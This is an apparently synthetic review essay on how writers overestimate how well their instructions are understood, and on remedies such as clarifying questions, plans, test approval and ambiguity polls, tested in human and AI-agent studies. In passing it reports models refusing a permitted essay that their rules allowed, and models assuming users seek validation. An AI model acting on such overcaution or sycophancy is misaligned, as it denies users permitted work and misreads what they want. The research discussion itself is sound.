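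Nobody has measured those frequencies. The videos and forms in earlier experiments showed people everything they needed to mention, and the deletion tests had no human writers. Researchers could combine the two methods by having people learn one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, including its constraints, over several days and then write the request from scratch. Agents would attempt the task with each person's request and with the complete one, and the difference in success rates would measure the effect of the omissions people actually make. If the writers also predicted how often the agent would succeed with each version, researchers could see whether the writers expected their own omissions to matter.

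## Trials of remedies in human communication

Suppose a supervisor expects a new employee to understand 80% of her instructions, but he understands 55%. She could close this gap by lowering her expectation to 55%, which would make her better calibrated but leave him as confused as before. She could also close it by writing instructions that he understands 80% of the time. Or she could leave both figures unchanged and check his understanding before he starts work, so that fewer misunderstandings cause harm.

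In trials with people communicating with each other, asking them to think harder about the other person has mostly failed. Giving them new information about what that person thinks or understood has worked better, although much of the evidence comes from students describing geometric figures.

### Imagining the other person's view

The usual advice is to take the other person's perspective, and most people believe it works. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 online participants about experiments in which people judged others. About 68% predicted that people told to adopt the other person's perspective would judge more accurately than people given no instructions.

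The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos, such as which emotion a face expressed or whether a smile was genuine. Those told to imagine being the stranger said they had tried harder to see things from that person's point of view, but they were slightly less accurate than the control group, by 0.26 standard deviations. This harm is not well established, because it was statistically significant in only 4 of 17 comparisons, and one of the tests with smiles gave the opposite result. In nine more experiments, participants mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or a stranger. Imagining the other person's view slightly reduced accuracy on one of three measures and did not improve it on the other two.

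Taking another perspective made people less egocentric, but a less egocentric judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed their spouses agreed with them. Someone who sets aside her own view needs better information to replace it, and when she imagines the other person's view, she can draw only on what she already believes about that person. *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* reports four experiments in which people estimated how many novices would know the answers to trivia questions. Relying less on their own knowledge did not make their estimates more accurate.

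Eyal and colleagues wanted to test insight, so they avoided relying on situations where two people's views were already known to differ in a particular direction. Speakers' errors do have a direction, since speakers tend to overestimate how well they are understood. Any instruction that made them more pessimistic would therefore usually bring their average estimate closer to the truth, but they still wouldn't know which sentences had failed.

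Even that limited benefit may not occur. *Can the curse of knowing be lifted* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2020) directed people's attention to another person's perspective, before the task in one experiment and during it in another. Neither instruction reduced their tendency to project their own knowledge onto that person. In one experiment by this group, with more than 200 participants, people who knew that a speaker was being sarcastic were more likely to think an uninformed listener would hear sarcasm. Training them to attend to the listener's perspective made no detectable difference.

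### Asking instead of imagining

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. They recruited 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree or disagree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. Partners answered aloud without giving a number, so these predictors still had to convert the answers into ratings.

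| Strategy | Thought they got right, out of 20 | Got right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choice | 12.6 | 4.9 | 38.5 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 13.5 | 4.0 | 47.7 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 13.5 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 14.5 | 7.4 | 35.1 |
| Asking about all the statements | 14.8 | 8.6 | 31.0 |

Asking about every statement raised the number of exact predictions by about three quarters. It reduced overconfidence much less, because the people who asked also believed they had done better. The differences in overconfidence across the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. But with only about 20 couples in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

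The gap in this table is related to the overestimation gap, but it concerns how well people understood someone else rather than how well they expected to be understood. People who had found a much better method felt only slightly more confident than people who had not, with average ratings of 7.55 and 7.30 out of 10. Someone choosing a remedy may therefore see little reason to prefer asking, even after trying both methods.

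Asking also helped only with what people asked about. Predictors who discussed half the statements were as accurate on that half as those who had discussed everything, but no better than the control group on the rest. Hoch chose statements that were unrelated to each other, and insight would spread further among related opinions. Even so, this is a serious limitation for someone giving instructions. A manager who suspects that the word "inactive" is ambiguous can ask a colleague what it means to him, but she will not ask about a condition she hasn't thought of.

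### Incentives, feedback and markets

Economists have long suspected that biases found in psychology laboratories would disappear if people had money at stake and could learn from their mistakes. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested this using forecasts of company earnings. They gave 51 business students financial reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 figures included and guessed what the first group had predicted on average.

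A student free of the curse of knowledge would ignore the true figure. To measure how far it pulled each guess, the researchers calculated

bias = (guess − uninformed group's average) / (true figure − uninformed group's average)

If the uninformed students predicted $3.00 on average and the company earned $4.00, an informed student who guesses that they predicted $3.00 has a bias of 0. One who guesses $3.60 has a bias of 0.6, and one who guesses $4.00 has a bias of 1, the same guess they would make if the uninformed students had known the actual earnings.

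Nineteen informed students earned $1 for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Another 13 earned the same and also learned the right answer after each guess. Both groups were biased, and feedback made no consistent difference. The design supports Camerer and colleagues' conclusion that feedback does not reduce the bias, but not their conclusion that incentives do not, because there was no unpaid group for comparison. The experiment shows that the bias can persist despite a small reward, which is compatible with the taste test in which a $50 prize reduced it.

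Trading reduced the bias more. In two markets with nine experienced traders each, informed students traded an asset that paid a dividend equal to the uninformed group's average prediction. A trader who let the true earnings influence her would pay too much for some assets and too little for others. By the end of trading, the traders' estimates were about half as biased as those of students who had worked alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies.

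The researchers' explanation is that less biased traders acted slightly more often, and so revealed their better estimates to everyone else. Traders with below-average bias made 55.8% of the bids, offers and acceptances, excluding those of the trader in the middle of the ranking. Traders also seemed to know how accurate they were, since their guesses of their accuracy ranks correlated with their true ranks at 0.58 in one market and 0.78 in the other. The speakers in the Beijing experiment had nothing like this self-knowledge, but the traders guessed their ranks after the experiment, when they had seen how their estimates turned out.

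The market itself may not have caused the improvement. The traders and the students who worked alone came from different universities, and the traders made three estimates for each company instead of one. The study is also old, and 18 traders is a small sample for a claim about markets. For ordinary communication, it suggests that a person's estimate may improve when less biased people can contradict it, but few people who write instructions work in a setting like that.

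Experience with a subject can worsen egocentric bias. In a 1999 study by Hinds, experts predicted how long beginners would need for tasks such as saving and erasing a voicemail message on a mobile phone. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds also tried techniques to correct the underestimates, but the experts resisted them. Camerer and colleagues treat hindsight bias, the tendency to think that one knew something all along, as the same error directed at one's own past. In a 1996 experiment, Pohl and Hell found that warning participants about hindsight bias did not reduce it.

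### Showing writers what readers made of the text

Feedback has worked much better in experiments where writers learned how well readers understood what they had written. Traxler and Gernsbacher (1992) asked people to describe geometric figures so that readers could pick each one out from similar figures. Half the writers then learned how well their readers had done, and all the writers revised their descriptions. Those who received feedback improved their descriptions more than the others did. In a second experiment, writers who had received feedback on one set of figures also wrote better descriptions of a new set.

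In three experiments, Traxler and Gernsbacher (1993) then had half the writers perform the task that their readers would later face. These writers revised their own descriptions more successfully than writers who did something else. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that reading other people's descriptions helped simply by supplying good phrases to copy. Rijlaarsdam, Braaksma and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Readers in Writing Development*, review both papers and describe the benefit as perspective-taking. However, the method is very different from the imagined perspective-taking that failed in Eyal's experiments, because these writers had to choose a figure using only someone else's description and could experience for themselves what an unclear one was like.

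Two later studies with school pupils help show which part of the experience matters. Holliway and McCutchen (2004) had pupils describe tangrams, figures made from a few flat geometric pieces, and gave everyone one sentence of feedback on whether their description had worked. One group then revised straight away. A second group first rated three descriptions by other pupils and suggested improvements. A third group first tried to match three such descriptions to the right tangrams. The matching group made the best revisions and wrote the best new descriptions. Rating other pupils' descriptions helped only the younger pupils, and only when they wrote about new figures. Perhaps someone who has to choose between two figures notices immediately when a description fits both equally well, while someone rating the description can miss this because it sounds clear.

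Sato and Matsushima (2006) compared feedback with advice to think about the reader. Writers described a geometric figure for readers who would try to draw it. In one experiment, writers whose instructions emphasised what readers would need spent longer planning and wrote longer, more complex descriptions. In another, telling ninth-graders to attend to the audience did not by itself improve their texts, but letting them see and hear how younger pupils had understood the descriptions did, and the benefit carried over to later writing tasks. A longer text may therefore show only that the writer was trying to help.

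All these experiments used figures, which makes success easy to measure but leaves out much of what makes instructions hard. Every reader wants the same thing from a description of a tangram, and the writer has the whole figure in view. Schriver's work in the early 1990s is closer to ordinary instructions. She gave college students transcripts of readers thinking aloud as they worked through a text, including where they became confused. The students practised revising the texts in response. According to Rijlaarsdam and colleagues, both junior and senior writers got better at diagnosing problems caused by missing information, and at anticipating problems in texts that no reader had commented on.

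That result is the most relevant to the third link in the chain, because it concerns omissions and the skill carried over to new texts. It also gives some reason to think that experienced people can learn, despite Hinds's results with experts, although expertise in writing differs from expertise in a text's subject. The evidence is more than thirty years old and comes from a writing course, where students knew to look for readers' problems, whereas people drafting instructions at work have no such prompt.

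### Why feedback helped writers but not forecasters

Feedback seems to have helped Traxler and Gernsbacher's writers but not Camerer's students. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues also report that feedback improves people's judgements of another person's perspective. In their group's earlier work, telling people to focus on that perspective had no effect.

One likely reason for the difference is that feedback on one case is more useful for later cases in some tasks than in others. A student who learns that the uninformed group expected one company to earn $3.00 has learned almost nothing about the next company, whereas a writer who learns that readers confused two triangles because she never said which way they pointed can mention direction in every later description. Similarly, Eyal and colleagues found that insight into one opinion did not extend to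 unrelated opinions. If this explanation is right, feedback should correct recurring omissions, such as forgetting to give a date range, but do little about the omission of a condition that matters in only one task.

A study of six-year-olds suggests that seeing both sides of an exchange also helps. Sonnenschein and Whitehurst (1984) taught children a game in which a speaker describes one of two objects clearly enough for a listener to choose it. Some children practised speaking and others practised listening. A third group watched two dolls play and judged both whether the speaker had been clear and whether the listener had chosen correctly. These children later did very well at speaking and listening, although they had practised neither, and they were better at criticising other people's messages than the children who had practised. Children who watched only the speaker or only the listener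 improved at that one role. Adults already know much of what these children were learning, so the size of the effect doesn't show how much a professional would gain. But the result fits the experiments with older writers, who improved when they could compare a message with what someone did in response to it.

### Having the listener say it back

A speaker can also check whether the listener has understood each message as it is delivered, instead of trusting their own impression. In teach-back, a doctor or nurse asks a patient to explain in their own words what they have just heard, and explains again if the answer is wrong. In aviation, a pilot reads an instruction back to the air traffic controller, who listens for mistakes.

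The two routines catch different errors. Repeating a message word for word reveals mishearing, and would have caught the mistake on the ticket made out to "Y. Bass". It does not reveal a difference in meaning, so an employee can repeat "close the inactive accounts" perfectly and still close the wrong ones. If he says "so I'll close any account with no logins for six months", a manager who meant two years without a purchase will notice the mistake at once. Saying what one is about to do reveals even more, because it can expose an assumption about something neither person has mentioned.

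The best-known hospital trial of having listeners summarise what they have heard combined this step with several other changes. It tested I-PASS, a routine for handing patients over at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, which is the incoming doctor's summary. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after doctors on the children's wards adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Hand-offs took no longer than before.

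This is better evidence of practical benefit than any of the laboratory studies provide, because the researchers counted harm to patients, but it is weak evidence that restatement itself helped. The first four letters are a checklist for the outgoing doctor, and the hospitals also ran workshops, observed hand-offs and campaigned to change habits. The study had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes over the same period. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and it is unclear what the other three did differently.

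The checklist and the summary should prevent different failures. A doctor going off shift might know ten important facts about a patient and mention seven, of which her colleague takes in five. A checklist could prompt her to mention the three she left out. A summary by her colleague would reveal the two he missed, but she would notice her own omissions only if the summary happened to remind her of them. In the Chicago hand-offs, the outgoing interns believed they had passed on the information that their colleagues failed to report, so a summary might have caught many of those failures.

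To separate the two effects, a hospital could assign some wards to use only the checklist, some only the summary, some both and some neither. Researchers would record the conversations and count facts that the outgoing doctor never mentioned separately from facts that the incoming doctor failed to take in. The checklist is more relevant to egocentric bias because it is the only part of I-PASS that addresses omissions directly, and it doesn't require the speaker to judge what the listener knows. However, it can prompt only for the kinds of information that its designers foresaw.

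### Comparing several readers' answers

Software teams face a similar problem when they write requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Writers tend to see only the meaning they intended. In *Exploring Requirements*, Gause and Weinberg (1989) recommend an ambiguity poll, in which several people read the requirements and separately answer a question that forces them to interpret the text, such as how much the finished product would cost to build. If one says $10,000 and another says $1 million, they are probably imagining different products. The team can then ask why they gave those figures to find the words they read differently.

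The method does not depend on anyone noticing an ambiguity. Each reader may be certain that the text has one meaning, as long as they are not all certain of the same one. The chance of exposing a misreading with n readers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability that any one reader will take the text differently from its author. If 20% of readers would misread a requirement, one reader exposes the problem 20% of the time, three readers 49% of the time and ten readers 89% of the time.

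The formula assumes that readers interpret the text independently, and colleagues often don't. If ten teammates all learned the meaning of "inactive" from the same manager, they will agree and the poll won't reveal the ambiguity, even though an outside contractor would have read the word differently. Discussing the text before answering would have a similar effect. The readers should therefore resemble the people who will use the requirements and write down their answers before comparing them.

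What readers are asked to do matters as much as which readers are chosen. Readers asked "Is this clear?" are likely to report whether they feel they understand, which is an unreliable guide to whether they do. If they all sort the same twenty accounts instead, the author can compare their answers line by line. A well-chosen example can also expose an omission, provided somebody thinks to include it. If one of the twenty accounts belongs to a customer who is suing the company, readers may disagree about whether to close it, and the author may realise that the instruction needs an exception for legal disputes.

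### Effects on predictions, messages and errors

The remedies act at different points, so a good result for one does not make another unnecessary. The last two rows of this table describe what the methods can do by design, because I-PASS did not isolate the effect of restatement and the result for several readers was calculated rather than tested in a trial.

| Remedy | The speaker's prediction | The message | Errors caught before harm |
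|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other person's view | No reliable improvement | Longer, but no better in one comparison | None |
| Incentives, feedback on predictions, markets | Markets halved the bias, but feedback alone did not reduce it | Not the target | None |
| Seeing readers use the text | Writers anticipated more problems after Schriver's training | Better, including on new tasks | Those that appear before the final version |
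| The listener's restatement | Corrected for that message | Changed only if the speaker explains again | Misunderstandings of what the speaker said |
| Comparing several readers | Corrected where readers disagree | Better if the author rewrites it | Ambiguities that divide the readers |

The best-supported way to improve the message itself is to show writers what readers did with their text. Several research groups have found that this helps both schoolchildren and adults, and the improvement has carried over to new texts. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the groups used nearly the same kind of task. Markets come closest to correcting the prediction, but that evidence is older, comes from only 18 traders, and concerns estimates of company earnings. Restatement and comparison of readers mainly catch errors. They can work even if the speaker remains just as overconfident,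 which may be an advantage because that confidence has been hard to change.

Improving the message may not close the overestimation gap, because the writer's confidence may rise too. Eyal's couples gained 3.7 correct answers out of 20 by asking, but they also thought they had gained 2.2. If the supervisor rewrites her instructions, her employee's understanding might rise from 55% to 70%. But if her expectation also rises from 80% to 90%, because she knows how hard she worked on them, the gap shrinks only from 25 points to 20. The new instructions help him considerably, but she is still likely to skip the final check because she now expects only one instruction in ten to fail, when three in ten will.

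## Trials of remedies on specifications for AI systems

Most of the remedies that help people understand each other now have a counterpart in AI tools. An agent can ask questions, show its plan, offer examples of its behaviour for the user to accept or reject, or compare several readings of the same text. In trials between 2024 and 2026, questions and examples usually improved the results, while plans mainly changed how people reached them. But almost all the trials started from an intention the researchers had already written down, so they are better evidence of how well a tool recovers a known condition than of whether it can find one that the writer takes for granted.

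### Clarifying questions

Letting an agent ask questions before it acts can make a large difference. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested this on 171 database requests that left something unspecified, as "rank the products" leaves out what to rank them by. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the queries and also played the user, answering from a record of each request's intended meaning. The agent got 22.8% right when it had to answer at once and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask questions, though some of the gain may come from exploring. The researchers kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had all the missing information, so the 74.3% success rate should not be expected in ordinary use.

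The agent's accuracy rose from 64.9% when it was told to ask two questions to 88.9% when it was told to ask ten. When told to ask ten, it asked 9.5 per request on average, and about half of those concerned details that did not matter or that the user could not supply.

Planning the questions in advance helped, but the agent listed 4.1 questions on average and asked only 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and went ahead. The researchers then stored the list outside the conversation and blocked the final answer until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped every question. This raised its coverage of the known ambiguities from 80.8% to 87.5%. On a second set of requests, the change also improved coverage but lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.1%.

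Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tried to get the benefit of clarifying questions while having the agent ask fewer of them. They removed information from 250 reports of software problems and had a coding agent try to fix each problem. A simulated user who had the full report answered the agent's questions.

| What the coding agent had | Questions asked | Problems solved |
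|---|---|---|
| The incomplete report | 0 | 22.4% |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Answers to a small trained model's questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| The full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model's questions recovered three quarters of the points lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2). Both models still asked many useless questions, since the full report could answer only about 37% of what they asked. Users can easily share an error message, but few could say in what order a program's internal components run.

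A version of the small model trained without a reward for answerable questions solved only 24.4% of the problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the low score to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's input. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so that can hardly be the whole explanation.

Models differ in when they ask. According to *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, whereas Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone did not fix this, because models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that missed the gap. They trained a model by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply helped:

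reward = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

The reward for a question is log 3, or about 1.1, if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, and zero if the reply doesn't change it. Training of this general kind seems to work. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it judged correctly whether it needed to ask 84% of the time.

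A good question from the agent should bring out a condition that the writer left out because of egocentric bias, since the writer already knows it. But the agent has to detect that something may be missing, and real users are less ready to answer than simulated ones, which have the answer stored and never get tired. Some of the novices whom Shome and colleagues observed had trouble understanding what the agent told them.

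### Plans and stated assumptions

An agent can also state what it is about to do and let the user object. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for Microsoft Excel. The agent asks some questions, then shows a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can edit before the agent changes the spreadsheet. If the user ignores a question, the agent does not repeat it. Where necessary, it chooses an answer itself and lists it in the plan as an assumption.

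Twenty-four people worked on open-ended spreadsheet tasks with and without this mode. With it, they gave more of their requirements in reply to questions and fewer as later corrections, and they preferred working that way. The finished workbooks were not noticeably different, though with so few people the study could have missed a modest improvement. It seems that people who can watch a spreadsheet being built mostly get what they want either way. A plan might matter more for a prompt or a reward that will run unattended, since nobody will be there to make corrections.

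The user also has to read the plan. A more detailed plan gives them more chances to spot a mistake but takes more effort to read. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of how people used agents as everyday assistants, raises this trade-off. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to leave out low-level details. If the agent wrongly treats an assumption as one of these details, the user will not see it.

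Assumptions about the user are even less likely to appear in a plan. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to guess what the writer of a message wanted. When the message asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the guesses was "seeking validation". But people said they expected more objective answers from an AI system than from a person asked the same question. The models did not allow for this, so they misjudged what users wanted.

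Showing users such guesses might help, but several different guesses can sound right, so a user may approve one without much thought. In the study, annotators saw three guesses for each message, which the model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, and chose the best. They rated GPT-4o's guesses 4.3 out of 5 on average, but across the models they picked the top-ranked guess only somewhat more often than chance. The annotators had not written the messages, so they could not say what the writers wanted.

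### Examples to accept or reject

People often find it easier to judge a specific result than to describe everything they want. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested this with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Each programmer received a written task and had to pick the correct program from five that an AI system offered, or say that none was correct. In one condition, they saw all five programs. In another, they first approved or rejected two tests, each giving an input and the expected result, and a tool removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

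Participants were right 40% of the time without the tests and 84% with them. They took no longer on average and found the work less demanding. In a third condition they had to supply the correct result of each test themselves, and the success rate was 64%, which was not reliably better than 40%. (The 84% and 64% are probably statistical adjustments, as neither is a whole number of people out of 15.)

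One task shows why it was easier to approve an answer than to supply one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 approved it. When participants had to write the answer themselves, half wrote 3, although the task description included the instruction to start from 0.

*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example of a test revealing something the request left out. A user asks for "the shared elements from two lists" and rejects one of the tests a tool proposes. The rejection shows that an element appearing several times should be listed only once. The user may never have thought about repeated elements before seeing the test. Fakhoury's participants had a full description of the task, so their results show that tests help people choose a program, but not that tests help them discover what they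 forgot to say.

The same idea works for rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank examples of behaviour from best to worst, then check whether the reward ranks them in the same order. If there are no ties, their score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a reward gives a self-driving car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A way of driving that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather the car stayed parked. These four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking differs from the reward's on one of them, which gives a score of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The mismatch shows the designer that the penalty for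 a crash is too small. It would have to be above 90 points for staying parked to rank higher.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty game, for which about half of Booth and colleagues' experts had written faulty rewards. They picked the better reward 65% of the time from the numbers alone, 93% with this score, and 95% with the score and a chart of the two rankings.

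The improvement is large, but the participants had an easier job than a real designer. They did not write the rewards, and they received a ranking of 12 examples based on the game's true aim. A real designer would have to spend time ranking the examples and would need to include the right ones. If none of the examples showed the booking agent removing a stranger from a waiting list, a faulty reward could still get a perfect score.

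### Several readings of one text

The ambiguity poll, in which several people interpret the same requirements separately, is cheap to run with AI systems because one model can produce many answers. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, have a model write 20 programs from the same description, then group the programs that behave identically. They measure the disagreement as entropy:

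entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of programs in each group. If all 20 programs behave the same way, the entropy is 0. For the instruction to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", 90% of the programs changed the case of consonants only, and 10% changed the case of every letter before replacing the vowels. The entropy was therefore about 0.33, a sign that the instruction was ambiguous. The larger group was wrong, so a majority vote would have selected the wrong interpretation.

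Their system automatically rewrites unclear descriptions, using any examples of correct results they contain. It changed 24% of the descriptions in two standard collections, and success on those rose by 34%. *VClare* (2026) involves a person when one is available. It groups designs for computer hardware in the same way and asks for a decision only when several plausible groups remain, so the user is not asked about points on which all the designs agree.

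Li and colleagues also tested their database agent with only two drafts, having it write a second query independently and ask more questions if the two disagreed. This barely changed accuracy on the first set of requests, which was 74.3% without the second draft and 74.9% with it. On the second set, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 61.3%.

Broad written principles can also be read in different ways. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and gave them to 12 models from four companies. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which publishes detailed rules for how its models should behave. Three models, including one of those five, judged by majority vote whether each answer clearly followed those rules.

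When the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, all five failed this check in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they mostly agreed. If five different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may be the problem. For example, one rule may require a model to assume that the user means well, while another requires it to withhold information that could be dangerous. But at least one model passed in most cases of strong disagreement, so writers can use disagreement to decide where to look for faults in the text, but not as proof that there are any.

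The judges often disagreed too. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge accepted the course because nothing in it was false, while another rejected it because leaving out well-established science was inaccurate. Whoever wrote the accuracy rule may never have considered whether an omission counts as inaccuracy.

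### Asking for objectives before writing a reward

These checks all start with a draft, but Shi and Knox propose working out the objectives before anyone writes a reward. The designer lists as many objectives as possible, asks why each one matters, and keeps asking until the answers are goals in their own right. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so the reward should measure how long the trip takes. The designer then answers "would you rather" questions about imaginary trips, and the answers determine how much weight each measure gets.

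Asking "why" should discourage people from rewarding their own idea of the solution, as many of Booth's experts did. It may also bring up goals that nobody listed at first. But the later questions only cover measures already on the list, so if harm to other customers is missing, no comparison of imaginary bookings will include it. Shi and Knox present the process and its mathematics but report no trial on people.

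Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested a related process using language models in place of people. One model played the stakeholder, and another drew out its objectives and turned them into measures. Choices between imaginary outcomes then set the weights. The resulting rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving matched the intended ones better than rewards a model wrote directly.

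They also found that a model given an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced a reward no better than the one it produced with no description. Even someone who left nothing out of the description could therefore get a bad reward. No people took part in the study, so it does not show whether an interview helps someone remember a condition they consider obvious.

### One instruction, three checks

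Suppose Maria, who does the accounts for a small wholesaler, tells an agent to "email a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice older than 30 days". She means 30 days past the due date. She also assumes the agent will skip customers who dispute their bills, because everyone in her office knows she always phones them herself. Fifty invoices are more than 30 days past due, and customers dispute two of them.

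She first asks the agent to restate the task. It replies, "I will email every customer with an unpaid invoice issued more than 30 days ago." The word "issued" shows her that it is counting from the wrong date. If it had repeated "older than 30 days", she would have missed the error. Neither version mentions disputes, but both look complete to her.

She then has five models separately list the customers they would email. Three count from the date of issue and two from the due date, so their lists differ and she sees the ambiguity. All five lists include the two customers with disputes, because nothing in the instruction excludes them.

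Finally, she looks at draft emails. She would reject one to a customer with a dispute as soon as she saw it, but five drafts chosen at random from the 50 would include one only 19% of the time. The method that Fakhoury and colleagues use to choose tests would not help either. It gives higher scores to tests that divide the candidate programs more evenly and a score of zero to any test on which they all agree, and all five models agree about the disputes. She would do better to ask for one draft for each kind of customer on file, including those marked "disputed".

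| Check | Counting from the wrong date | Emailing customers with disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Caught if the agent names the date it uses | Missed |
| Five separate lists | Caught, because the lists differ | Missed, because the lists agree |
| Five random drafts | Caught if one shows an invoice that is not yet 30 days late | Caught 19% of the time |
| One draft for each kind of customer | Caught if one shows an invoice that is not yet 30 days late | Caught if the file records disputes |

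If the disputes aren't written down and only Maria remembers them, even the last check will find them only by luck. She might recognise a name, but the agent has no way to choose the right one to show her.

### When the model shares the writer's assumptions

The main objection to these remedies is that they may fail when the model makes the same assumptions as the writer. Such a model's restatement will sound right to Maria, and a very capable model may fill the gaps in her instructions so well that she never finds out about them.

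In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the program was supposed to delete "repeating" connections in a network. This could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping one copy of each. All 20 programs the model generated kept one copy, which was wrong, so the entropy was 0 and the description looked unambiguous. Generating more programs would probably not have helped. If the model had chosen the other reading even 10% of the time, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 programs used it.

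AI systems also often fill gaps in a request correctly without asking the user. Li and colleagues' database agent gave the right answer while leaving at least one ambiguity unasked about in 40.4% of their first set of requests. These cases made up more than half of its correct answers. A user who saw only those answers would have had no reason to improve the request.

A gap that the agent fills correctly does no harm until someone gives the same instruction to a different or updated model. Jia and colleagues found that descriptions repaired with one model improved other models' performance by 9.6%, so it can be worth writing down the first model's guesses. An agent could report the gaps it filled even when it was sure of the answer, but to keep the report short enough to read, it would need to mention only those where another answer would have changed the result.

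A mistake that every reader makes needs a different remedy, because there is no disagreement to reveal it. A concrete example can expose such a mistake. The description of the network included a correct result that none of the 20 programs produced. Jia and colleagues' system used that result to add the instruction "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and the model then wrote correct programs every time. Outside readers may also help, though different models are not necessarily independent. The three that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually agreed in their predictions of success and were usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the rules told them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Only a comparison with the text of the rules revealed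 that conflict. The writers of the rules might well decide that the refusal was right and the rule too broad.

Sometimes the writer and the model share a false assumption. If Maria and the agent both rely on the due dates on file, and a software update has changed them, rereading the instructions won't reveal the error. She would have to send a few reminders and see whether anyone complains.

Explaining the reason for a rule can help with cases that no check has covered. If Maria adds that the reminders are for people who have forgotten to pay, the agent has grounds for leaving out customers with disputes and those who have agreed to pay in instalments, even though she thought of neither group. A reason also helps the agent learn from her corrections. When she rejects a draft without explanation, the agent may conclude that it should avoid that customer, or large customers, or customers in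 that town.

But reasons leave more to the model's judgement than rules do, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how differently models can apply a broad principle. In Xu and Wu's tests, robots given only the purpose of a task did worse than those given full instructions. Adding reasons to rules is therefore more sensible than replacing rules with reasons, although none of these trials compared the same rules with and without reasons.

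### Whether people became better judges of their own instructions

None of these trials measured the overestimation gap for people who had written their own specifications. Several had no human specifiers. Participants in Kumar and colleagues' study wrote their own requests, but the study compared their experiences and finished workbooks rather than checking their predictions against what the agent did.

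Fakhoury and colleagues came closest. Participants rated their own success on a 20-point scale, averaging 13.5 without tests and 15.9 after approving or rejecting tests, a difference that chance could explain. If the ratings are treated roughly as percentages, participants felt 68% successful without tests, when they were right 40% of the time, and 80% successful with tests, when they were right 84% of the time. The gap between perceived and actual success almost disappeared, mainly because their choices improved. However, they were judging which program matched someone else's description, so the result does not show that they became better at predicting how a machine would understand their own words.

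Muslimani and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were in the rewards they chose. These ratings do not measure how often participants expected the rewards to work, and participants had not written the rewards themselves.

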